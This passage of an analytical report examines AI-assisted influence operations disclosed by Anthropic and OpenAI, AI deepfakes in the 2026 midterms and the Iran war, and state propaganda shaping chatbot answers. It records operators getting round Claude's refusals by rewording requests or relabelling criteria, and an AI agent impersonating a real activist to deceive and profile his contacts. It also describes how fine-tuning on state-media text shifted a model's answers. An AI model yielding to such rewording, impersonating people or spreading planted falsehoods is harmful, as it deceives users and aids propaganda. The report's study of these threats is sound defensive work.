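The sites took no consistent political side, which suggests that clients paid for particular slants. Anthropic found signs that one or more clients had a stake in the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda, but it could not identify them and found no evidence of government direction. Anthropic describes a heavy focus on the DRC, but it counted 318 articles on the subject, less than 4% of the total.

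Most of the articles attracted little visible engagement, and Anthropic rated the network Category Two. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before an audience could form. But the sites were already active on 11 September 2025, when they published almost identical articles about the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The report covers accounts removed from December onwards, so the network probably had at least 11 weeks to find readers. It may therefore have failed more because it is hard to get people to visit an unknown website than because of the ban.

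#### The Malaysian election platform

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a platform it could sell. The company presented the platform as a defence against disinformation, but in its own documents it advertised a "military-grade" system for political operations. The platform combined census data, election data and millions of voter records to target tensions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies.

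The company used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build dashboards for managing about 1,000 fake X accounts. The accounts behaved normally for a while before joining a campaign. Operators could set the number of artificial views for each target, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic does not identify a client.

The platform also supplied a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. Claude rewrote real Malaysian journalism for the site, which also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without naming the source. The operators also produced dossiers of allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude researched the allegations against named people and found no supporting evidence.

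Claude refused some requests completely and others in part. It identified one dossier as political defamation and objected to wording that openly described a psychological operation. The operators negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same result.

Anthropic found no sign that the content had reached real communities, and rated the operation Category Two. The company selling the fake engagement had a dashboard that showed figures in the millions for one senior official's account, but the company had an incentive to display large numbers. It also tried to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

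#### The radio station in Bangui

A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude every day to produce material for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017, according to an investigation by the research project All Eyes on Wagner that Anthropic cites. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023.

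The operator supplied topics and talking points that favoured Russia and the country's government and attacked France and the opposition. Claude turned them into scripts, posts, graphics and briefings, with instructions to avoid the formatting habits that reveal text was written by AI.

The operator also used Claude to manage staff. Claude drafted job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal process and contracts that required loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator scored employees' articles against political criteria and asked Claude whom to keep or fire. When Claude questioned the political weighting, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. The operator also tracked opposition politicians and forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents.

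Claude refused the most dangerous request, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

Anthropic rated the operation Category Four, the highest of the nine, because the station broadcast the content daily and local news outlets carried it. The operators also tried to get their material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists. But in Nimmo's main examples of Category Four, independent editors picked up material from the internet, whereas this operation already had a radio station, which Wagner had funded years before a language model could have written its scripts. The rating is therefore evidence that people could hear the content, but not that Claude increased the audience.

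#### The other six operations

Claude's effect is also hard to measure in the Russian state-media case. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and spread false claims about President Maia Sandu before the September 2025 election. Someone at a Russian state-owned outlet used Claude for on-screen captions and voiceover scripts, at least some of which were broadcast. In one instance, Claude marked claims as unverified and the user told it to present them as confirmed. RT and Sputnik would have published something without Claude, so their large audiences are not a measure of its effect. Anthropic gives a figure for only one post, which had about 2,000 views on Telegram.

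The operation linked to the MEK rated only Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which can miss harm to individuals. The operators instructed a shared AI agent to act as a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then talked politics with his contacts, who apparently didn't know that AI was involved. The operators also used messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Anyone the Iranian authorities could identify from these profiles might be in serious danger.

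The operator linked to the United Arab Emirates also wanted to reach a small but influential audience. This person used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists, and ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. Anthropic says in its summary of trends that someone delivered ghost-written testimony in a live session, but in its account of the case it says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached the intended audience.

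The Bangladeshi operation was much simpler. One person used 29 Claude accounts and a program that requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The operation produced at least 300 stories in about 100 of these batches. Other software turned the stories into videos for rural viewers with limited literacy and scheduled them on YouTube. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Videos matching the stories appeared on several platforms, but there was no evidence of a wider audience.

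### What OpenAI found in 2026

With *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. None of the first five, reported in May 2024, rated above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Nimmo, who by then was investigating such operations for OpenAI, told reporters that AI did not solve their main problem, which was getting content in front of people in a credible way (LAist).

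#### June: data centres and tariffs

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first seems to have belonged to a private company working for provincial governments. Its staff used ChatGPT to write comments, edit images and create comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Fake X accounts posted them beside links to real news. The second group produced cartoons attacking US tariffs and specified that they show President Trump but not Xi Jinping.

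ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. When the second group asked it to design a system for monitoring public opinion, it gave general advice on storing data but did not explain how to collect it. It also helped edit work reports, including the first group's plans for keeping accounts alive on Facebook.

OpenAI rated the activity Category One because most posts got little or no response. The company has a stake in this subject because it depends on data centres, and a related network of accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT user data had been compromised. OpenAI acknowledges that the campaign exploited existing public concerns. When a few fake accounts make an argument, that is not evidence that the argument is wrong or that foreigners started it.

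#### August: a borrowed think tank

In August OpenAI exposed accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website came from elsewhere on the internet, some with false authors. One article about migration bore the name of an Australian professor of food science. According to *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, by the Council on Foreign Relations, the site also claimed at least three current or former experts from the council, an American think tank, and none had heard of the institute.

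The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. They did not use it to write the articles, some of which seem to have gone through ordinary machine translation. One article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light". ChatGPT would probably have avoided that mistake, so the operators were not using AI everywhere it could have helped.

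OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of Category Three. Most posts had few views, but related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The company could not determine how the operators in Russia were connected to the institute or to the people in Israel who seemed to represent it.

#### October: false fronts in Latin America and the press

The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October was the first it had rated Category Five. The operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a nationalist leader, because his movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War.

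A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operation received its rating because of that response.

ChatGPT's known contribution was fairly small. The operators mostly used it to write reports to their superiors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials, but the decisive step in the Peruvian case was a fake email to schools, which did not require AI. OpenAI warned that the operators had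 taken credit for events they did not cause.

An Iranian operation exposed in the same report depended more on ChatGPT. Its operators used the model to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors under the names of seven fake authors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

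This contrast is unusually informative because the same operators used the same model in both efforts. The main difference was that existing publications carried the articles. But some of these publications had weak safeguards. One fake author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American website, where anyone can sign up and post without prior staff review.

OpenAI concluded that the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. This conclusion fits the Russian operation better than the Iranian one. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write authentic-sounding English, and that a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier.

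OpenAI's ratings of influence operations rose from One in June to Three in August and Five in October, but this does not show that AI was making the operations more effective, because operators used ChatGPT differently each time. It wrote most of the known content in the June campaigns, only promotional posts in August, and mainly internal reports in the Russian operation that reached furthest.

### What the models changed inside an operation

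The best independent evidence on production is still the *PNAS Nexus* study by Wack and colleagues, in which a Russian-linked site published more, and on a wider range of subjects, after it adopted generative AI, with no detected loss of credibility. But this before-and-after comparison has no control group, so extra money or staff could explain some of the increase. The survey experiment measured how people responded to articles that researchers showed them, not how many people found the site by themselves. The site may have had few readers, as seems to have been the case for the French agency's sites, which also published plenty of articles.

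In most of the other cases, the models did much more than write propaganda. They helped build the Malaysian company's software and drafted the Iranian institutions' operating manuals. They also did a lot of routine office work. For example, as early as 2025, a Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write its own performance review, according to KPBS (2025). Such work makes an operation cheaper or easier to manage without making its propaganda more convincing, so tests of persuasion would not detect it.

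Refusals often changed what operators asked for, but seldom stopped them. In Bangui and Malaysia, operators reworded their requests after Claude objected. In a Chinese case that OpenAI reported in February 2026, ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Weeks later, the same user made requests that suggested the campaign had gone ahead anyway (CyberScoop). A refusal can still prevent a specific harm, such as a ready-made accusation that a named person is a militant.

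None of the nine operations Anthropic described used Anthropic's strongest class of model. Anthropic first offered a model of this class for general use in June 2026, so for most of the period the operators had no ordinary way to get one. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of what they would do with a stronger model.

### What developers cannot see

A developer can see what people ask its model to do, but usually loses track of the results once they leave its platform. Anthropic then has to search for matching posts or rely on other investigators. For example, it could not identify all the channels that used the Bangladeshi stories or work out how much of Russian state media's output involved Claude. An operation's reported reach may therefore be too low, because it leaves out any copies that investigators did not find.

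The February case shows how little of an operation one company may see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls the operation China's "cyber special operations". OpenAI had evidence of only one ChatGPT account involved, but the reports its user uploaded described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local computers. OpenAI might never have learned of the operation if that user had written the reports without ChatGPT.

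Operators also move between models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian group that returned after an earlier ban and tried other companies' AI tools to make videos. Politology may be another example. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found possible links between Politology and the Latin American operation but did not formally attribute the operation. If the links are real, one Russian organisation was using Claude in Africa and ChatGPT in Latin America, and each developer saw only the activity on its own model. Sharing information can help developers find such operations. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI, and the one in Bangui after a tip from the group behind All Eyes on Wagner.

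Developers' monitoring also misses operations that run on open-weight models. This is probably one reason journalists and officials, rather than an AI company, exposed the agent campaigns the *New York Times* described. If careful operators prefer open-weight models, developers' reports will overrepresent careless ones. Some of the operators that developers caught were very careless. The Iranian propagandists, for example, hid their location with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks but repeatedly told Claude where they worked.

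Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Many of them involved complex software, but most influence operations may not. Readers also can't calculate a success rate, because they don't know how many smaller operations the companies removed without describing them. The reports may leave out hundreds of trivial failures as well as skilled operations that nobody caught, so they could make influence operations look either more or less effective than they are.

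The companies have stronger evidence of misuse than of uplift. Anthropic says that Claude let Russian media workers produce far more than they could have alone, and that the Iranian plans would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. Both claims are plausible, but Anthropic did not measure how long the work would have taken without AI or with a free open-weight model. A developer also has some incentive to present its model as powerful and its investigators as effective. These weaknesses matter particularly for OpenAI, which relies on monitoring instead of pre-release tests to manage this risk.

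## Has AI-made disinformation changed public opinion, elections or wars?

Nobody has shown that AI-made disinformation decided an election or changed the course of a war. Campaigns and governments now produce much more synthetic media than they did in 2024, and some of it gets tens of millions of views. There is far less evidence that it changes people's beliefs, and hardly any that it changes their behavior. But most of the research could easily miss a small, slow or rare effect.

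### From production to effect

Warnings about AI and politics often combine four claims that each need separate evidence: more fake content exists, people see it, they believe it, and it changes what they do.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| More fake content exists | Repeated random samples of what circulates, checked the same way each time | Lists of known cases, which leave out undetected fakes |
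| People see it | The number of different people who saw it | View counts, which can include repeat views and bots |
| People believe it | A comparison between people who saw a fake and similar people who did not | Survey experiments with single fakes |
| It changes what they do | A comparison with how they would otherwise have voted, paid or fought | Field experiments on ordinary campaigning, but not on fakes |

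The number of votes a fake video changes can be far smaller than its view count. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fake video about a politician gets 1 million views before an election. Subtracting repeat views, bots and foreigners leaves 200,000 voters who saw it. If 30% of them believe it, that makes 60,000 people, but most of them already disliked the politician. If 1% of the believers change their vote, the video has changed 600 votes. A news report could give the view count accurately and still badly mislead readers about the video's effect on the election.

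The final step is the hardest to study because researchers need to know what would have happened without the fake. A randomised experiment could show this, but they can't ethically spread a lie to half of an electorate. They rely instead on experiments with honest persuasion, surveys, and cases where a fake appeared and something happened afterwards. In October 2026, DiResta still considered it an open question whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns influence public opinion.

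### The case that supply is not the problem

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that making misinformation cheaper matters little, because production costs were not what limited it. More supply would spread further only if people wanted more misinformation than they could find. But false stories are already free and plentiful, and the average internet user consumes very few of them. A small group of very active users consumes most of them. These users stand out for their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not for better access. Conspiracy theories are available online everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. People's attention is also limited, so a new fake mostly competes with older ones.

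Simon and colleagues give a similar answer to the worry that AI will make misinformation more convincing. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. AI can also help reliable journalists. They cite an estimate that, because people read far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation.

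If someone reads 98 reliable articles and 2 misleading ones, a 50% increase in misleading articles adds one, and a 1% increase in reliable articles also adds about one. This estimate assumes that one true article cancels out one false one, but an extra report about the budget doesn't correct a false story that a candidate has been arrested.

A third worry is personalisation. Simon and colleagues reply that a language model can tailor a message but does not deliver it, so the cost of reaching people remains. This part of their argument has held up well. In the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring arguments to the individual added very little to their persuasiveness.

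Later evidence has weakened other parts. In 2023 there was little proof that AI could be especially persuasive, but in experiments since then, conversations with chatbots have shifted people's views by about nine points. Simon and colleagues also set aside, as entirely speculative, the idea that chatbots might pose as real people, form relationships and then pass on misinformation. By 2026 an operation linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK had used an AI agent to impersonate an activist in conversations with his contacts. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

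Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add evidence that mass persuasion rarely works, whatever tools a campaign uses. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US election cycle. Yet an analysis of 40 earlier field experiments estimated that campaign contact and ads had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections, and nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. A larger study targeted 2 million persuadable voters with social media ads for eight months and found small effects on turnout. Another study removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on their political knowledge, opinions of the candidates or turnout.

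These are much better tests of real behaviour than survey experiments, and they make it unlikely that a flood of ordinary AI-written campaign messages would transform an election. But they tested open campaigning, often among voters who had already heard so much from both sides that one more advertisement would add little. A fabricated event, such as a candidate's sudden withdrawal, would be new to voters.

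### The 78 deepfakes of 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, tested the sceptical view against a year of elections by examining every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, so 39 of the 74 political cases (53%) showed no intent to deceive.

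For each deceptive case, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or voice actor, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or by mislabelling real footage, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. In one cheap fake from India, an editor cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent would win.

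The best-known AI fake of 2024 was a recorded phone message, sent in January, in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary election. The magician who made it said it took 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message. The consultant who commissioned it received a $6 million fine, which suggests that the audio was not the main cost of the operation.

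This is good evidence that deepfakes gave propagandists little uplift in making single items in 2024. It is weaker evidence about volume. Almost anyone can afford one $300 video, but 1,000 would cost $300,000. The count also leaves out most of what general-purpose models do in an influence operation, such as running personas and answering replies, because the database is made up of publicly known examples of AI-made content. It would also miss any deepfake good enough to escape notice.

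PolitiFact reports that AI played little part in two of the largest falsehoods late in the US campaign, the invented story about immigrants eating pets and false claims about the government's response to two hurricanes. Politicians and ordinary users could spread both without fake footage, which fits the argument that willing audiences matter more than tools.

### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, AI-made video had become a normal part of American campaigning. Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. These figures come from the journalism institute Poynter, as reported in a short Nieman Lab item (Deck, 2026).

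The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found 33 AI advertisements worth about $20 million in May. By early September it had found 164, worth just under $80 million, and by 11 October 220, worth more than $137 million. In 2024 it had detected less than $50,000 of such spending (Rogelberg 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Part of this growth may reflect more thorough searching.

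Even in 2026, the advertisements the group identified were a small part of total spending. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) put spending on all political advertising in the cycle at almost $3 billion by 9 August. The $80 million the group had traced to AI by early September is less than 3% of that.

Most of the advertisements did not disclose their use of AI. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) found no disclaimer on 69% of the advertisements it had identified by September, and those without one accounted for 78% of the spending. By October the share without one was above 70%. The true share is probably higher, because the group found some of the advertisements by searching for disclaimers, which made it more likely to find those that had one.

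Undisclosed use of AI is not always deceptive. The total includes advertisements that used AI only for something like stock footage of a handshake. At the other extreme, an advertisement by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. A video that the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released in March is harder to classify. It showed an AI-generated Talarico reading social media posts aloud. According to PolitiFact (2026), Talarico had written the posts, but the footage was fake.

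A Senate campaign can pay to show these advertisements on television, so it doesn't have to find an audience the way an influence operation does. The midterms are therefore strong evidence that more synthetic content exists and that people see it, which are the first two claims in the table.

Evidence on the other two claims is much weaker. After Republicans suffered heavy losses, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country and won anyway. But the result can't show that the Republicans' advertisements had no effect, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without them. Voters were worried about the cost of living and the Republican president was unpopular, so Republicans might have lost by more or by less without the advertisements.

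A better test would randomly assign areas to see either an AI-made attack or a conventional one with the same message. Without AI, campaigns would probably have bought ordinary attack advertisements, so the conventional version is the right baseline for measuring uplift. In Barari and colleagues' survey experiment, fake scandals were about as credible in text and audio as in video, which suggests the difference would be small.

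Campaigns may get better at using AI. In *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), Javaid expects the data that AI companies gathered in this election to help them aim future advertisements at very specific audiences. Tailoring has added little persuasive effect in experiments so far, so better targeting might improve efficiency more than persuasion.

Reach figures are scarce for other recent elections, such as Moldova's in September 2025.

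### The war with Iran

Synthetic footage reached much larger audiences during the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Recorded Future, a security intelligence company, concludes in its July assessment, *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), that AI made Iran's existing methods faster and more polished without changing its strategy. The company considers the total volume of synthetic content more important than any single fake.

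In the first two weeks, AI-generated images and videos showed fake scenes of missile strikes on Tel Aviv, captured American soldiers and burning US facilities. On 1 March Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and a fake video of the ship on fire circulated at the same time. Recorded Future also cites the monitoring company Cyabra, which traced AI-generated videos of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families to 47 fake accounts. The videos had more than 40 million views, and hundreds of them probably came from two or three prompts.

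The largest figure comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. According to Recorded Future, the institute found that Iranian diplomatic accounts had nearly 1 billion views in 50 days and 22 million likes, 30 times their level before the war. These accounts posted AI-generated memes mocking American leaders, such as a video of Jesus slapping President Trump. But the view count covers everything the accounts posted, and Iranian diplomats would have attracted more attention during a war even if they had posted only text.

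Much of the popular material was also not meant to fool anyone. The best-known series showed Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as Lego figures. Its makers, a group called Explosive Media, said AI let them produce a two-minute video in about 24 hours. Such videos may still have shaped feelings about the war, but view counts don't show whether viewers changed their minds, already agreed or only liked the song.

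The war complicates the argument about demand. Simon and colleagues reasoned that extra supply would matter if people wanted more than they could find, and considered this unlikely in normal conditions. In the first days of a war, huge numbers of people want footage and very little verified footage exists. Iran's internet blackouts made the shortage worse. This probably helps explain why fake accounts that might have had almost no audience in peacetime reached millions.

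None of Recorded Future's examples shows that a fake changed a military decision. Governments usually have their own sources, and the US Navy could check directly whether its aircraft carrier was on fire, but the public often has nothing better than a video. If synthetic footage affected the war, it probably did so indirectly, through public support or morale, and the available figures measure neither.

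It is also unclear how much of the most popular content came from the Iranian state. A representative of Explosive Media told the BBC that the government was a customer, and state media redistributed the Lego videos almost immediately. But Recorded Future found no proof that the state had produced them.

### When real evidence looks fake

Disinformation may do harm even if few people believe it. If voters know that anyone can fake a video, they may doubt real ones, and a politician caught on camera can say the recording is fake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend".

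People have dismissed real footage as fake. In 2024 a claim went viral that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake because the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the plane was angled away from the crowd and that thousands of people had been there. During the protests in Iran in January 2026, state media broadcast an AI-generated video of a pro-government rally. After the war began, other people dismissed large, genuine pro-government rallies as AI-generated, including some that *New York Times* photographers had recorded. Outsiders therefore had trouble judging how much support the government had.

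In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether false denials help politicians, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real political scandal and then saw an invented response from the politician. One type of response stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed the politician's opponents to rally supporters. Both raised support for the politician among participants who had read about the scandal, including those from the other party, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. The denials had little effect when participants had seen the scandal on video.

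The exception for video may not last. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available, and a denial that seemed absurd then might sound plausible now. Repeating them with current viewers would show whether video still protects against false denials. The experiments also used one-off responses in a survey, whereas in real life journalists and opponents would challenge the politician's story.

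Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt that the liar's dividend depends on AI. People could fake convincing photographs decades ago, and politicians have long dismissed damaging evidence. In their view, whether a denial works depends more on partisanship and on how much people already trust the politician. The Schiff experiments are consistent with this view, since denials worked there against written reports, which can be false without a deepfake. AI may still make denials more useful by helping politicians dismiss recordings, which used to be harder to dispute.

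A general loss of trust would be harder to measure. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to conclude, "I don't know what to believe anymore". Nate Persily of Stanford University makes a similar point in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), but describes AI as worsening a loss of faith in institutions that was already under way. Surveys can track that loss, but can't easily separate AI's contribution from other causes. The Schiff experiments found no reduction in general trust in the media after a false denial, although a single denial is weak evidence about the effects of years of exposure.

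Constant warnings about deepfakes may give people a reason to doubt all videos. According to the Ash Center, Persily said in 2024 that "AI panic is itself a democracy problem" because media coverage can make a few deepfakes seem like many.

An experiment that tests people only on fake videos would miss this harm, or even make it look like progress, so studies have to include real videos too. Suppose viewers believe 80% of real videos and 50% of fake ones. After a year of warnings, they believe 60% of real videos and 30% of fake ones. They fall for fewer fakes, but they are no better at telling the two apart, and they now reject 40% of real videos, up from 20%.

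### Rare, well-timed fakes

Even if the average fake has no effect, one that appears at the right moment might matter a great deal. It would be most dangerous when a decision is close, there is no time to correct the lie, and the result is hard to reverse. The night before an election meets these conditions, and so might the few minutes a military commander has to decide whether an attack has begun.

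People have already used AI-made fakes to try to influence elections and a war. The Biden phone message came shortly before a primary, and the poorly made video of President Zelensky telling soldiers to surrender appeared in the first weeks of a war. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake television news report on Facebook showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of the vote, so the video could hardly have changed the outcome, and we can learn little from this case about the effect it would have had in a race decided by a few hundred votes.

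Studies of average effects are bad at detecting rare successes. If 999 out of 1,000 fakes had no effect and one moved 20,000 votes, the average would be 20 votes per fake, which no election study could detect. Researchers who tested 50 of the fakes, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of missing the one that worked. Even if they included it, participants would see it in a survey on an ordinary day, without the confusion that made it effective. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues has the same limitation, since it measured the average effect of an argument repeated over eight weeks.

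Election results provide only limited evidence about the effects of AI-made disinformation. A 2024 review by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, as described by Government Technology, examined more than 100 national elections held since 2023. It identified AI interference in 19 and found no clear sign that results had differed significantly from what polls had predicted. But polls are often wrong by a few points, so this comparison could not reveal a half-point shift in a close race. It would also miss the effect of a fake that circulated early enough to change the polls themselves.

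Even if the reviewers would have noticed every changed result, a 15% chance of AI interference changing the result each time would still leave about a 5% chance of seeing no changes in 19 elections (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Finding no clear effect in 19 elections can therefore rule out that AI interference usually decides elections, but not that it decides one in ten. This is not a reason to think that the true rate is close to one in ten.

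A weakness of the argument from rare events is that almost no evidence could refute it, because every failed fake can count as one of the 999 expected to fail. The argument also applies equally to forged letters, edited recordings and rumours, which long predate AI. Someone who wants a single fake recording on the night before an election can use a cheap voice cloner or hire an impersonator, so a general-purpose model may add very little.

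Such a model could matter more by increasing the number of attempts. If each fake has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious crisis, 100 fakes have about a 1% chance of causing at least one, and 10,000 fakes have about a 63% chance. An agent that follows the news could also wait until a particular lie would be believable. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and the odds stay the same. People and platforms would probably become more suspicious long before the ten-thousandth fake, including of real recordings.

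## Can falsehoods be planted in the chatbots people rely on?

Falsehoods can be planted in chatbots, although the best-known attempt seems to have achieved less than early reports suggested. Many people now ask chatbots about the news, so a general-purpose model can pass disinformation to its users even if no propagandist uses it to write anything. Face-swapping and voice-cloning tools don't carry this risk because people don't ask them about the news. Falsehoods can get into a chatbot's answers through its training text, the web pages it looks up, or the company that runs it.

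| Route | Who can use it | When answers change | How the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes a lot of text, especially governments that control their media | When the developer trains its next model | Filter the data and train again |
| Live web search | Anyone whose pages rank well for a question | As soon as search engines list the pages | Block the site |
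| Control of the model | The company, or an employee with access | Almost immediately, if someone changes the model's instructions | Restore the instructions, or retrain the model if the change came through training |

### Propaganda in the training data

Where a government controls the press, its version of events can reach a model in four steps:

1. The government scripts some news stories and censors criticism.
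2. Newspapers, apps and ordinary websites repeat the wording, and web crawlers collect the copies.
3. A developer trains a model to predict the next word in this text, which makes the repeated phrases more likely in the model's own answers.
4. A user asks a political question, and the model answers in similar terms without naming a source.

Readers of a state newspaper can see who published it, but language models "separate the message from the messenger". Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers who studied this process, said this in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

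Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, tested the steps in six studies, most of them about China. They first searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for five-word sequences from Chinese state-coordinated media. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, as many as 24% matched. The researchers then gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed 3% to 10% of them correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web pages, so the material was probably in their training data.

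To test cause and effect, the researchers further trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model, on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese to questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. The researchers' article in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports that the model called China an autocratic country before the extra training and a democracy when asked the same question afterwards. The researchers warn that documents added late in training influence models more easily, so the same articles might have less effect if a developer mixed them in from the start.

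Commercial models showed the pattern this experiment predicts. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, where the press was less free, models also favoured the government more in that country's own language. Solomon Messing, another of the researchers, reports on his website, solomonmg, that the pattern holds in current models, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries.

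The comparison between countries can't prove that state media caused the difference, because languages such as Turkmen also have less text online and developers may put less work into balancing answers in them. The Chinese studies make the state media explanation much more convincing, but only for China. A more favourable answer isn't necessarily false, since it may just leave out criticism. Good Authority says there is no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence models, so any influence may largely be a side effect of propaganda meant for their own citizens.

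The language of a question doesn't always affect the answer as expected. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, asked four open-weight models about ten contested claims from the war in Ukraine. The models shared a common base but had been adapted for different language communities. The Ukrainian-oriented model was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when asked in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly. With only four models, the result could be due to details of how each was adapted, but developers can't assume that training a model for Ukrainians will protect it from Russian propaganda.

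#### Has anyone poisoned training data on purpose?

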